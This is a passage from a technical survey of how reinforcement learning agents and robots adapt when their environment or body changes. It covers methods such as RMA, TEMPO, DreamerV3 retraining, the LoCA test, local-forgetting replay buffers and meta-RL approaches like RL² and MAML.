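$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda\Big[\big(\hat P(\phi(o),a) - \phi(o')\big)^2 + \big(\hat R(\phi(o),a) - r\big)^2\Big]$$

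where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the error of the ordinary learning algorithm, *o′* is the next observation, *r* is the reward and λ sets the influence of the two models.

For example, suppose one of the old features was the agent's position in a corridor, so that a step to the right always added 1. The first model pushes the new encoder to find something in the picture that also rises by 1 with each step to the right. An encoder that counted from the wrong square would still match the first model, but the second model would then predict the reward in the wrong place. Together, the two models push the encoder towards the old features, although nobody tells the agent how pictures relate to coordinates.

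Sun and colleagues tested the method in seven environments. In three, images replaced a short list of measurements. In another three, simulated bodies gained many more sensors, in one case raising the number of measurements from 17 to 145. In the seventh, the agent lost its reading of a ball's speed and had to infer it from the nine most recent observations. The method learned faster than starting from scratch in every environment. It also did better than keeping the old policy head and training only a new encoder, so replacing the encoder alone is not always best. The gain was smaller for the two-legged Walker2d, whose movements are harder to predict.

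The method assumes that each new observation corresponds to some old one, with the same rewards and the same effects of actions. A higher-resolution camera meets this condition because shrinking its images recovers the old ones. If the body also gets heavier legs, training with the fixed models will lead the encoder to features that no longer describe how the body moves. The method makes relearning more efficient but not quick, since the agent still needs rewards and a full round of training.

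### Inferring hidden physical properties

A change in the body may not be visible in the images an agent receives. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026), a simulated walker that worked from images did well in its training conditions but became unreliable when its torso was three or five times heavier. A heavier torso looks the same, so the agent can detect the change only from how the body moves.

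In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) taught a four-legged robot to infer such properties within a fraction of a second. Training has two phases, both in a simulator, where the exact physical conditions are known.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 numbers describing the weight and position of any load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, and the friction and height of the ground. A small network compresses these into eight numbers, *z*. The policy receives *z* along with the robot's current state and last action. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains both networks together over 1.2 billion steps, so *z* comes to hold the information the policy needs to walk well in those conditions.

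A real robot has no direct measurement of the floor's friction, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate *z* from the last half second of states and actions (50 of each). This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on ice or under a heavy load. The true *z* is available in simulation, so the module can learn by supervised training. During this phase the robot walks using the module's estimates. These are poor at first, so the training data include stumbling, which would be missing if the data came only from a robot that always walked well.

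On the real robot, the policy chooses actions 100 times a second, and the adaptation module updates *z* ten times a second. None of the networks' weights change. When the robot steps onto an oily patch and slips, the estimate of *z* shifts, and the policy changes its gait.

The module does not have to identify the true friction or weight. If a heavier load and weaker motors call for the same correction, it does not need to tell them apart. In simulated tests where conditions changed about once a second, RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs, compared with 76.2 per cent for a policy that received the true *z*. The success rate was 62.4 per cent for a single policy trained to tolerate all the conditions and 56.5 per cent for a version that estimated the physical properties themselves.

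The real robot crossed the oily patch in 90 per cent of attempts and walked down outdoor stairs in 70 per cent, although it had not trained on stairs. It could also carry 12 kilograms, its own weight, after training with no more than six. It sometimes fell at sudden drops or when rocks blocked several legs at once. The robot had no camera, so it could react to an obstacle only after touching it.

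RMA assumes that movement and conditions are related as they were in training, and that the policy has learned a suitable response. Either assumption may be wrong for a kind of change that the designers left out of training, such as a bent leg. A later comparison suggests that they may also be wrong when a property that was varied in training goes too far beyond its training range.

### Updating a predictor at every step

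*Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics* (Yoshimura and Tanaka, 2026) compared RMA with a method that needs no training on varied conditions. The method uses an echo state network, which has a fixed layer of randomly connected units whose activity depends on recent observations. Within the network, only a simple output layer learns, and it predicts the next observation. The policy receives this prediction alongside the current observation.

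After every step, a method called recursive least squares recalculates the predictor's output weights to fit recent observations, with older errors counting for less. With the setting used for a simulated running cheetah, an error from 60 steps ago counts less than 5 per cent as much as a new one. The predictor can therefore change within a few dozen steps, while the policy's weights stay fixed.

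Yoshimura and Tanaka suddenly changed the friction of the ground after 500 steps of running. The table gives the average total reward.

| Method | Normal friction | 4 times normal | 7 times normal | 10 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 6,541 | 5,358 | 3,396 | 3,054 |
| Varied training | 4,544 | 5,419 | 4,960 | 3,164 |
| RMA | 4,233 | 5,102 | 3,039 | 1,957 |
| Echo state network | 5,046 | 5,261 | 5,022 | 3,777 |

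The echo state network did best at the highest friction, where RMA did much worse than even the ordinary agent. At seven times normal friction, its lead over varied training was too small to be meaningful. When nothing had changed, the echo state network earned 23 per cent less reward than the ordinary agent.

On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the network did better than varied training at wind strength 8, scoring 930 out of 1,000 compared with 542, but worse at strength 9.5, scoring 96 compared with 232. An accurate prediction helps only if the policy responds to it correctly, and this policy had trained without any wind. Recursive least squares can also overreact to noisy sensors.

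### Using old values to correct the policy

The value function, which developers often discard after training, can also guide adaptation. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) keeps it fixed and continues to train the policy towards actions with higher estimated values, which requires no reward. The method, TEMPO, concentrates on stored situations with low estimated values, such as slips. It also adds a small bonus for actions whose value is uncertain, so the policy relies less on overconfident estimates.

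The researchers attached weights to the lower legs of a real four-legged robot and let it adapt for four minutes. Its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150. In simulation, TEMPO also improved a robot that was already using RMA, so the two methods can work together. The other policies had trained only on flat ground in unvaried conditions, so they may have had more room to improve than policies with broader training.

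TEMPO assumes that the old value function still ranks actions roughly correctly. This is plausible for a robot that has to keep its balance with a heavier leg. The assumption fails in the Door Key game if the yellow key stops working, because the old values still favor using that key. Training on them would only make the policy more likely to choose it.

### Relearning how the world works

If old values may be misleading, an agent with a world model can relearn the effects of its actions and compute new values from them. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) do this without new rewards, which a robot in space often cannot measure. They start with DreamerV3, a successor to the DreamerV2 agent described earlier. After a fault, they freeze its encoder and reward predictor and update only the part that predicts how states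 change. They then train the policy on experience simulated by the updated model, using rewards from the frozen predictor.

One study simulated a rover with a locked wheel, a spacecraft with three of its 12 thrusters disabled and a robot arm with a bent screwdriver. The original policies failed in all three cases. Within an hour of simulated operation, the agents quickly regained part of their performance, but it then became unstable and declined, especially for the spacecraft and the arm. Agents that received true rewards did much better and nearly matched agents retrained from scratch.

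The likely cause is that the frozen reward predictor's input keeps changing. The predictor uses the model's internal description of the situation, which the part that is still learning helps produce. As that description drifts, the predictor's scores become less reliable. The method also needs far more computing power than current space hardware can supply.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) makes fewer assumptions and retrains both the world model and the policy. Its agent, also based on DreamerV3, compares the observations and rewards it predicted with those it receives. Retraining starts when the prediction error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average, and uses only experience from after the change. It ends when the score and several internal measures of learning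 have settled.

Researchers trained a one-tenth-scale model car in a simulator and then moved it to a real track, where it drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving became stable after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, but it took about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes, to reach the reward it had earned in simulation. It spent much of the extra time learning to drive faster and corner more tightly. They then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20 per cent, and the car needed about 10,000 steps to settle on a slower way of driving.

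The socks hardly affected the average prediction error, because only the car's turning speed became much harder to predict and the average included many other measurements. Monitoring the reward as well therefore helped, but it means that the method, unlike PAD or TEMPO, needs rewards after deployment.

Retraining everything does not guarantee recovery. When a simulated four-legged robot lost two thirds of the speed in one hind leg, it usually regained a stable walk within about 5,000 steps, but in one run the measures never settled and the agent did not recover. Robots also have to make mistakes before they can learn to avoid them. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that an inspection robot with a faulty joint should perhaps learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover on another planet may have to keep trying even if it damages itself further.

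## Why do agents with learned world models still adapt slowly, and what helps?

In tests since 2020, several leading agents with learned world models have failed to adapt quickly when their environment changed. In principle, a world model should make recovery quick, because it stores facts about the world separately from the decisions that depend on them. If a road closes, the agent should be able to correct one prediction, plan again and choose a new route from anywhere in town. The tested agents struggled mainly to keep the rest of the model accurate while correcting the part that had changed.

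### One changed fact, many changed decisions

A world model estimates the reward r̂ for each action in each state and the probability p̂ of each next state. Planning turns these estimates into values by repeating one update:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big]$$

Q-learning makes a similar correction, but only for steps the agent has taken, whereas a planning agent can update any state without moving. In the earlier example of a vanished reward, the planning agent would therefore need seven trips, the same as an agent with successor features, instead of the 97 needed with Q-learning. Unlike the agent with successor features, it can also adapt to a blocked road, because its model stores single steps.

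*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) recounts that Dyna, an early design that learns a model and uses it for extra practice, adapted to changes in small navigation experiments, where it stored what it learned in tables. Larger problems need neural networks, where it is harder to change one fact without affecting others.

### The LoCA test

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which measures how well an agent applies a new fact across its behaviour. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, T1 and T2, and reaching either one ends the episode. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside it cannot leave. Training has three phases, and the agent gets no signal when the phase changes.

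| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

With a discount factor of 0.97, T1 is the better goal in phase 1 unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the cut, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T1. Changing one reward therefore changes the best action across most of the environment. In phase 2 the agent sees only the area around T1, so it has to combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about the rest of the environment. The picture experiment described earlier tested people with a similar design.

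In the original version, scoring takes place in phase 3. The researchers regularly pause training, start the agent about halfway between the goals, and record the fraction *f* of test episodes in which it reaches T2 in time. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If tests are 1,000 steps apart and the fraction is 0, then 0.5, then 1 from there on, the regret is 1,500. An agent that already adapted fully in phase 2 has a regret of zero.

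Van Seijen and colleagues first tested simple tabular agents on a 25-by-4 grid. The table shows the agents' regret, in thousands of steps, when they learned the changed task from scratch and in the LoCA test.

| Agent | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ), another model-free method | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Model with full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| Model with full planning, a tenth of the learning rate | 78.8 | 0 |
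| Model that predicts one step ahead, limited planning | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Model that predicts two steps ahead, limited planning | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Model that predicts five steps ahead, limited planning | 34.5 | 34.8 |

Agents that learned a task quickly did not always adapt quickly when it changed. With a low learning rate, the full planner learned the task from scratch more slowly than Q-learning but adapted perfectly. Among the agents with limited planning, the one that predicted five steps ahead learned fastest from scratch but adapted slowest.

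### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, which searches ahead with a learned model and had already set records on Atari. They used a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, where the cart had to be almost still. At its best setting, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free agent. MuZero therefore adapted better but still needed retraining, even though the task's state consists only of the cart's position and speed. PlaNet, which plans inside a model learned from images, could not learn the original task, so they could not judge how well it adapted.

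In phase 3, even model-free agents can learn from new experience everywhere. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues therefore moved the scoring to phase 2 and made it pass or fail in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). Test episodes can start anywhere, and an agent passes if its average return is close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2.

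They applied this version to Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to hold its tip on a target. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learned phase 1 well from images, but neither adapted in phase 2. Emptying the replay buffer when the task changed and refilling it with 50 episodes of random actions did not help.

### Four causes of failure

Wan and colleagues traced these results to four causes, two in how agents plan and two in how their models learn. One planning fault is updating only the value of the agent's current state. In phase 2, such an agent lowers the values around T1, but values everywhere else still reflect a reward of 4. On a grid, Wan and colleagues compared two agents with the same kind of model. At each step, one updated the value of a randomly chosen state, while the other updated only the value of its current state. They did equally well in phase 1, but only the agent that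 updated random states adapted. MuZero has a similar weakness because it computes new value targets only for states along the episodes it has played.

The other planning fault is a model that depends on the old policy. A prediction two steps ahead from one action depends on what the next action will be. By the end of phase 1 the agent nearly always heads for T1, so the model's predictions include that habit. Phase 2 brings no new experience outside the T1 zone, so the predictions there don't change. An agent with this fault mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, scoring lower than Sarsa(λ), which kept walking to T1 and collecting 1 point.

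DreamerV2 and PlaNet failed because of their replay buffers. After the reward at T1 drops from 4 points to 1, a large buffer still holds many visits that earned 4. A model that averages the old and new samples predicts less than 2 for T1 only when more than two thirds of them are new (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2). Until then, T1 looks like the better goal. With its old buffer, DreamerV2 overestimated the reward at T1 throughout phases 2 and 3. Balloch points out that Dreamer trains its world model and policy on the same batches from the buffer, so sampling those batches uniformly can slow both after a sudden change.

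Emptying the buffer removes the old rewards but causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains only on new data. The network's predictions share weights, so each update that improves predictions near T1 also changes predictions for other places. Samples from those places would normally correct these changes, but in phase 2 the cleared buffer received new data only from around T1. DreamerV2 then predicted the reward there correctly, but its reward predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong.

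Researchers still can't predict well how much an agent will forget. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks in reinforcement learning. The usual remedy for forgetting is a large replay buffer, but this also keeps outdated rewards in the training data.

Wan and colleagues showed that an agent without these four faults can pass. Their adaptive linear Dyna describes each state with a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, so learning about one place hardly affects the others. It plans from states the agent has visited. On Mountain Car, it came close to the best possible return in phase 2, even with randomness added to the environment. A version with neural networks failed with every buffer size they tried. With longer training in phase 2, it eventually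 lost its prediction of the reward at T2 altogether.

### A buffer that forgets locally

When an ordinary replay buffer is full, it deletes its oldest sample, wherever that sample came from. The LoFo buffer, introduced in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), instead deletes the oldest sample from the neighbourhood of the new one.

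The agent first has to learn which states are neighbours. It starts by acting at random and trains a network *f* that turns each state into a list of numbers. For a state *s*, a state *s′* one action away and a set of other states *s̄*, the training error is

$$L = \|f(s) - f(s')\|^2 + \Big(\beta - \sum_{\bar s} \|f(s) - f(\bar s)\|^2\Big)^2$$

The first term pulls states that are one action apart together. The second pushes the others away until their squared distances add up to about β. The agent then freezes *f* and handles every new sample in the same way:

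1. It measures the distance from the new state to every stored state.
2. It picks out the stored samples within a chosen radius.
3. If their number has reached a chosen limit, it deletes the oldest of them.
4. It adds the new sample.

If the limit is three and the buffer holds three visits to T1 that earned 4 points each, every new visit, which earns 1 point, replaces one of them. The average reward in that neighbourhood falls from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. The samples around T2 stay in the buffer however long the agent remains near T1.

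Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues added this buffer to the neural version of Dyna that had failed before, and the modified agent passed the LoCA test on Mountain Car and on a small MiniGrid room. On Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. In MiniGrid, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return for a while and then declined. At first, new rewards outnumbered old ones near T1 and the buffers still held samples from elsewhere, but they later lost those samples.

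PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, and deleting single samples would leave gaps, so the researchers kept the sequences and applied local forgetting to a separate list of states. When a state leaves this list, the agent keeps the recorded movement but stops training on the state's reward. With this change, both agents passed the test on the Reacher arm, and DreamerV2 also passed a version in which the targets moved between episodes. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 for T1. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5, the value expected from equal numbers of old and new samples.

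These tests changed only the rewards, in environments that random actions could explore. If a new wall appears, two states that were neighbours may become far apart, and the frozen network would not reflect the change. The agent also compares each new sample with the whole buffer, which takes more computation as the buffer grows. Reaching a goal with the Reacher arm took only about 25 actions, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect longer tasks to require better planning too.

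### Separate predictions for separate regions

Local forgetting corrects the training data but still updates one network for the whole environment. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) also divides the model. The agent explores at random and groups states by the rewards they bring. In the LoCA environments, it always found three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. Each group has its own list of samples and its own output for predicting rewards, but all groups share the rest of the network.

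A classifier detects rewards unlike those seen before. When one appears, the agent identifies its group, deletes that group's samples and retrains only that group's reward output, so learning about T1 cannot change the prediction for T2. The agent still plans with all three outputs.

Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer all passed with this design and adapted much faster than with the LoFo buffer. Results were similar when rewards varied randomly and when the ground around T1 also became slippery in phase 2. The design added almost no memory or computing time, whereas a version with a complete model for each group took three times as much of both.

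LoCA suits this method because its one changed reward coincides with one group. A change that affects parts of several groups would be harder to isolate. The result on slippery ground is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The version with shared layers retrains only a reward output, so it passed without relearning how the slippery zone behaves. The agent didn't need to know that to recognize that T2 had become the better goal from elsewhere.

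### A table built by a neural network

Another way to protect old facts is to store them outside the network. *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation* (Corneil, Gerstner and Brea, 2018) introduced a method that does this, VaST, before the LoCA test existed. VaST uses a neural network to convert each camera image into a short code, usually 32 zeros and ones. Similar images tend to get the same code, so the agent can treat codes as states and record in a table which code follows which and what reward each action brings.

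A separate process recalculates the values in the table about 6,000 times a second, starting with those that would change most. If the network later assigns a stored image to a different code, VaST removes the old entries and adds new ones. If a code has no record, VaST estimates its values from the codes that differ from it in the fewest digits.

Corneil and colleagues reversed the rewards in a three-dimensional maze to test their model-based agent, VaST. Horizontal arms gave 1 point and vertical arms took 1 away until the rewards were swapped after 200,000 steps. VaST recovered quickly whether its replay memory held 100,000 or 500,000 steps, while two model-free agents recovered faster with the smaller memory. This is probably because VaST's network never trains on rewards, so replaying old steps cannot train it toward the old goal.

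This test was easier than LoCA, because the agent started from random positions and could visit every arm after the swap. In another experiment, more like LoCA, a dead end in an H-shaped maze began to teleport the agent to a spot near the reward after 400,000 steps. Without help, VaST found this shortcut in only two of five runs. When the researchers steered the agent through it once, it began to use the shortcut regularly after about 20,000 steps, or 160 episodes. One observation was enough for the agent to start adapting, but it had difficulty finding the shortcut on its own. DreamerV2 had the same difficulty with the safe lava described earlier. LoCA avoids this difficulty by placing the agent next to the change.

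VaST learned to play Pong but had less success on other Atari games. Corneil and colleagues suspect that in many of these games each state can be reached in only one way. A table would then offer little advantage, because what the agent discovers on one route would not help it on the others.

### Discarding old data after a change in the body

Unlike LoCA, which changes one reward in one place, a weaker motor changes the result of nearly every step, so most stored experience becomes outdated at once. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) compared three responses to such a change, using DreamerV3 agents on a simulated two-legged walker. All three began from the same trained agent and kept its encoder and policy. The first kept its full buffer of about 150,000 steps and continued training. The second, the changepoint-aware agent, cut the buffer to the newest 10,000 steps, so that new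 experience replaced the old data within roughly 10,000 frames. The third kept its data but reset the part of the model that predicts movement and rewards.

The table gives the average return over three runs after each change.

| Change | Frames since the change | Keep everything | Restart the model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
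| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that kept all its data did not recover in this time. Restarting the model eventually worked, but performance collapsed a second time while the new model learned. Discarding data avoided most of that second collapse, and the two methods ended with about the same performance.

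In these comparisons, Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change. In a separate test, the agent detected doubled gravity itself by applying CUSUM to its world model's error. It compared this error with a moving average of recent errors so that ordinary learning would not trigger an alarm. In all three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms beforehand, and the agent recovered as well as it had with perfect timing.

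However, even the best agents regained only about half of the walker's original score of about 900. Some of the loss may be unavoidable for a robot with weak motors or a doubled load, and the experiment did not measure the best score still possible. Discarding old data also did harm when the change was smaller, because much of that data was still accurate enough to be useful. With gravity at 1.5 times normal, the agent that kept everything returned to about 900, while the one that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716.

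*Before We Adapt* (2026) argues that an agent should first consider whether it needs a new learning phase. If its earlier behaviour still applies, it should reuse its world model directly. Prediction errors alone cannot show whether new learning is needed, because predictions can get worse while the old policy still works.

Domberg and Schildbach, whose method also retrains without old data, halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint on the same simulated walker. Within 10,000 steps it was walking again, with slightly less reward than before. The damage was sometimes so mild that it barely changed the walker's gait. The result shows that an agent can recover quickly without old data, but they did not test an agent that kept its old data, so it is unclear whether discarding the data sped up recovery.

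### How much weight should old data get?

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the choice as a problem of estimating one number, such as the strength of a motor. The agent has $n_o$ old measurements and $n_f$ fresh ones, each with noise variance σ². The true value has shifted by M since the old measurements. Old data adds a systematic error if M is large, but leaving it out makes the estimate noisier. The weight on old data that gives the smallest expected squared error is

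$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{n_f}{n_o} + \dfrac{n_f\,M^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose we have 100 old measurements and 10 fresh ones, each with noise variance 1. If nothing has changed, the best weight on the old data is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. The best weight falls to 0.5 with a mismatch of 0.3, and to 1 ÷ 11.1, or about 0.09, with a mismatch of 1.

An agent that samples its whole buffer evenly gives old data a weight of 100 ÷ 110, or 0.91, whether or not anything has changed. This weight is ideal when nothing has changed, but with a mismatch of 1 it gives an expected squared error of 0.84, more than eight times the 0.10 from fresh data alone. Always using only fresh data is no better, because its error is 11 times the minimum when nothing has changed. The best weight for old data also falls as fresh data accumulates. With a mismatch of 0.3, it drops from 0.5 with 10 fresh measurements to 0.09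 with 100.

The formula leaves out most of what makes deep reinforcement learning difficult, including changes in the policy and forgetting in the network. Yang and colleagues used it to predict when discarding data should help, and tested the prediction with DreamerV3 on the same walker. One agent sampled from its full history, and another sampled only from its newest 10,000 steps, about 20 episodes. A third used a buffer in the style of WMAR, which keeps a broader range of past experience. The table gives average returns over the 90,000 frames after each change, from five runs each.

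| Condition | Full history | Newest 10,000 steps | Varied history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength halved and restored every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Recent data worked much better after lasting changes and much worse when the old conditions kept returning. The varied history matched or beat the other two in all three changed conditions, although differences as small as 484 versus 481 mean little. It lost 120 points when nothing changed, and it was not always best elsewhere. On a simulated cheetah with a damaged motor, it gained 111 points over the full history, while recent data gained 184.

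The agent limited to recent data started at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues imposed the limit 40,000 frames before the change and its score was already lower when the change came. In separate runs, they cleared the buffer once, at the moment of the change. After a lasting loss of motor strength, this agent scored 425, compared with 288 for recent data and 220 for the full history. When the old conditions kept returning, it scored 312, compared with 487 for the full history. Clearing the buffer once, when the change happens, therefore works better than keeping only recent data, but it still does worse than keeping the full history if the change turns out to be temporary.

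A small buffer did not help by itself. An agent with 10,000 steps drawn at random from its whole history scored only 128 after the lasting change. The size of the change also mattered, as the formula predicts. When motor strength fell to 60 per cent, the agent using recent data scored 154 points less than the one using the full history, but it scored 68 points more when strength fell to 50 per cent.

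### Detecting a change is easier than choosing a response

Discarding data by age works only if the outdated samples are the oldest ones. Yang and colleagues measured how well age identifies outdated samples, using the probability that a randomly chosen outdated sample is older than a randomly chosen valid one. This probability is 1 after a lasting change, but it averaged 0.54 when conditions alternated every 20,000 frames, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. In tests with different rates of alternation, the benefit of recent data was already gone when the probability fell to 0.87.

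On a real robot, outdated samples aren't labeled, so Yang and colleagues estimated motor response by comparing the robot's commands with the changes in joint speed that followed. From this they estimated how large a change was and how well a sample's age separated old conditions from new ones. Their program chose recent data only if both estimates were high enough. It picked the better option in 19 of 24 recorded training histories.

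Most of the errors were wrong choices made after the program had detected the change. In all five runs with a lasting halving of motor strength, the program located the change within one episode, but it chose correctly in only three. It also had the complete recording, including data from after the change, whereas an agent in use would have to decide before it was clear whether the old conditions would return. Such an agent could reduce the risk by setting old data aside instead of deleting it, much as MBCD keeps its earlier models.

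The choice of agent can matter more than the choice of data. With one motor disabled, TD-MPC2, another agent with a learned world model, scored about 800 with its full history, compared with 232 for DreamerV3. Restricting TD-MPC2 to recent data raised its score by only 8 points, well within the margin of error. When conditions alternated, the same restriction lowered its score by 123 points. The harm from discarding useful data was therefore more consistent across the two agents than the benefit of discarding outdated data. The two studies of DreamerV3 share an author, a simulator and a main task, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

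### Newer world models and local changes

The DreamerV3 experiments are easier than LoCA in one respect, because gravity and motor strength affect every step and the agent meets evidence of the change wherever it goes. After a local change, as in LoCA, the agent has to revise one fact and keep the others without fresh evidence for them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* concludes that research on continual world models has not yet established whether agents can do this. Continual-Dreamer, for example, uses selective replay to retain what it has learned across a series of tasks, which is different from correcting part of it.

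In a related test, an agent explores without rewards and then must use what it learned in an altered environment. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) presents one such test, AutumnBench, which has 43 grid worlds and three types of task for each. It measures what an agent has learned about the environment separately from its skill at earning a particular reward. LoCA, by contrast, can show whether an agent discards an old belief without losing its other beliefs.

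Some world models may also need a separate variable to represent what has changed. Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive World Models*, trained the original Dreamer on simulated bodies whose target speed or required skill kept changing. Its internal state could in theory have included the current goal, but the agent failed in every case. They then added a variable that the agent inferred from its recent steps and rewards, and supplied it to the world model, the policy and the value function. This largely solved the problem, even when the goal changed during an episode. The agent had met such changes throughout training, so the result doesn't show that it could handle a kind of change it had never seen.

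An agent with an accurate world model can also adapt slowly because its policy can no longer adjust. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) traces forgetting to the policy and proposes countering it with rehearsal in imagined experience. However, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) finds that the more a policy has practised inside a pretrained world model, the worse it adapts once it gets real experience of the task. The paper compares ways of training the model through curiosity before the agent receives a task, in walking, object handling and an open-world game.

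## Can an agent be trained in advance to adapt?

Most of the methods described so far add something to an agent that has learned one task, such as a change detector, a different replay buffer or a rule for retraining part of the network. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) instead trains an agent to adapt. The agent practises briefly on each of many tasks, and training reinforces whatever helps it do well on the next one. Successor features prepare an agent for new rewards in a familiar environment, while meta-RL can in principle prepare it for any change its designers can build into the training tasks. The agent can then learn quickly by updating either its memory or its weights.

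### Learning in memory

In 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues introduced RL², and Jane Wang and colleagues published a method based on the same idea. Both use a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step, an RL² network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal showing whether the episode has ended. It plays several episodes of one task in a row, together called a trial, and its hidden state resets only when a new task begins.

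In RL², an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over whole trials. If the goal is on the left in one task and on the right in another, no single route does well in both. The network gets more reward if it stores where it found the goal in its hidden state and uses that information to choose later actions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent stores what it learns about a new task only in its hidden state. Rapid Motor Adaptation, the walking method described earlier, also adapts with fixed weights, but its designers chose what its memory should estimate, whereas in RL² training determines what the network remembers.

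Ideally, the hidden state acts as a belief about which task the agent is in. Run and Ding write this belief as

$$b_t(\xi) \propto p(\xi) \prod_{i \le t} p_{\xi}(o'_i, r_i \mid o_i, a_i)$$

where ξ is a possible task and p(ξ) is how common it was in training. Each factor in the product is the probability, in that task, of the observation and reward that followed one of the agent's actions. The network does not have to calculate this formula explicitly, as long as its behaviour changes as if it did.

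### Reversal in a two-armed bandit

Suppose a machine has two arms. One pays a point on 80 per cent of pulls and the other on 20 per cent. After each pull there is a 5 per cent chance that the arms swap, with no signal to the agent. Let *b* be the probability that the left arm is currently the good one. A reward from the left arm is four times as likely if that arm is good, so it multiplies the odds b ÷ (1 − b) by 4, and a miss divides them by 4. The agent then allows for a possible swap:

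$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,(1-b)$$

After a long run of rewards from the left arm, *b* settles at about 0.93. If the arm then misses once, *b* falls to 0.75. The agent should keep pulling it, because even the good arm misses one time in five. After a second miss in a row, *b* falls to 0.44 and the right arm becomes the better choice. The agent switches arms after two misses without changing any weights. A Q-learning agent with values of 0.8 and 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1 would need 14 misses in a row to switch.

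Memory lets the ideal agent reverse this fast only because its training included swaps. If the arms never swapped in training, the ideal agent leaves out the correction, so evidence for the left arm accumulates without limit. After 16 rewards in 20 pulls, this agent needs 13 misses in a row before it prefers the right arm, and after 80 rewards in 100 pulls, it needs 61.

A real network only approximates these calculations. *VariBAD* (2019) introduced a method that trains an explicit belief about the task by using it to predict states and rewards. According to the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the VariBAD agent's exploration in a small grid world was at most 14 per cent worse than ideal, but nobody has shown the same for more complex tasks.

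### Learning from good starting weights

In 2017, Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. An agent trained with MAML still changes its weights when it meets a new task, but it begins from weights that a few updates can adapt. For each training task *i*, the algorithm takes a gradient step from the shared starting weights θ and measures the error *after* that step:

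$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \min_{\theta} \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

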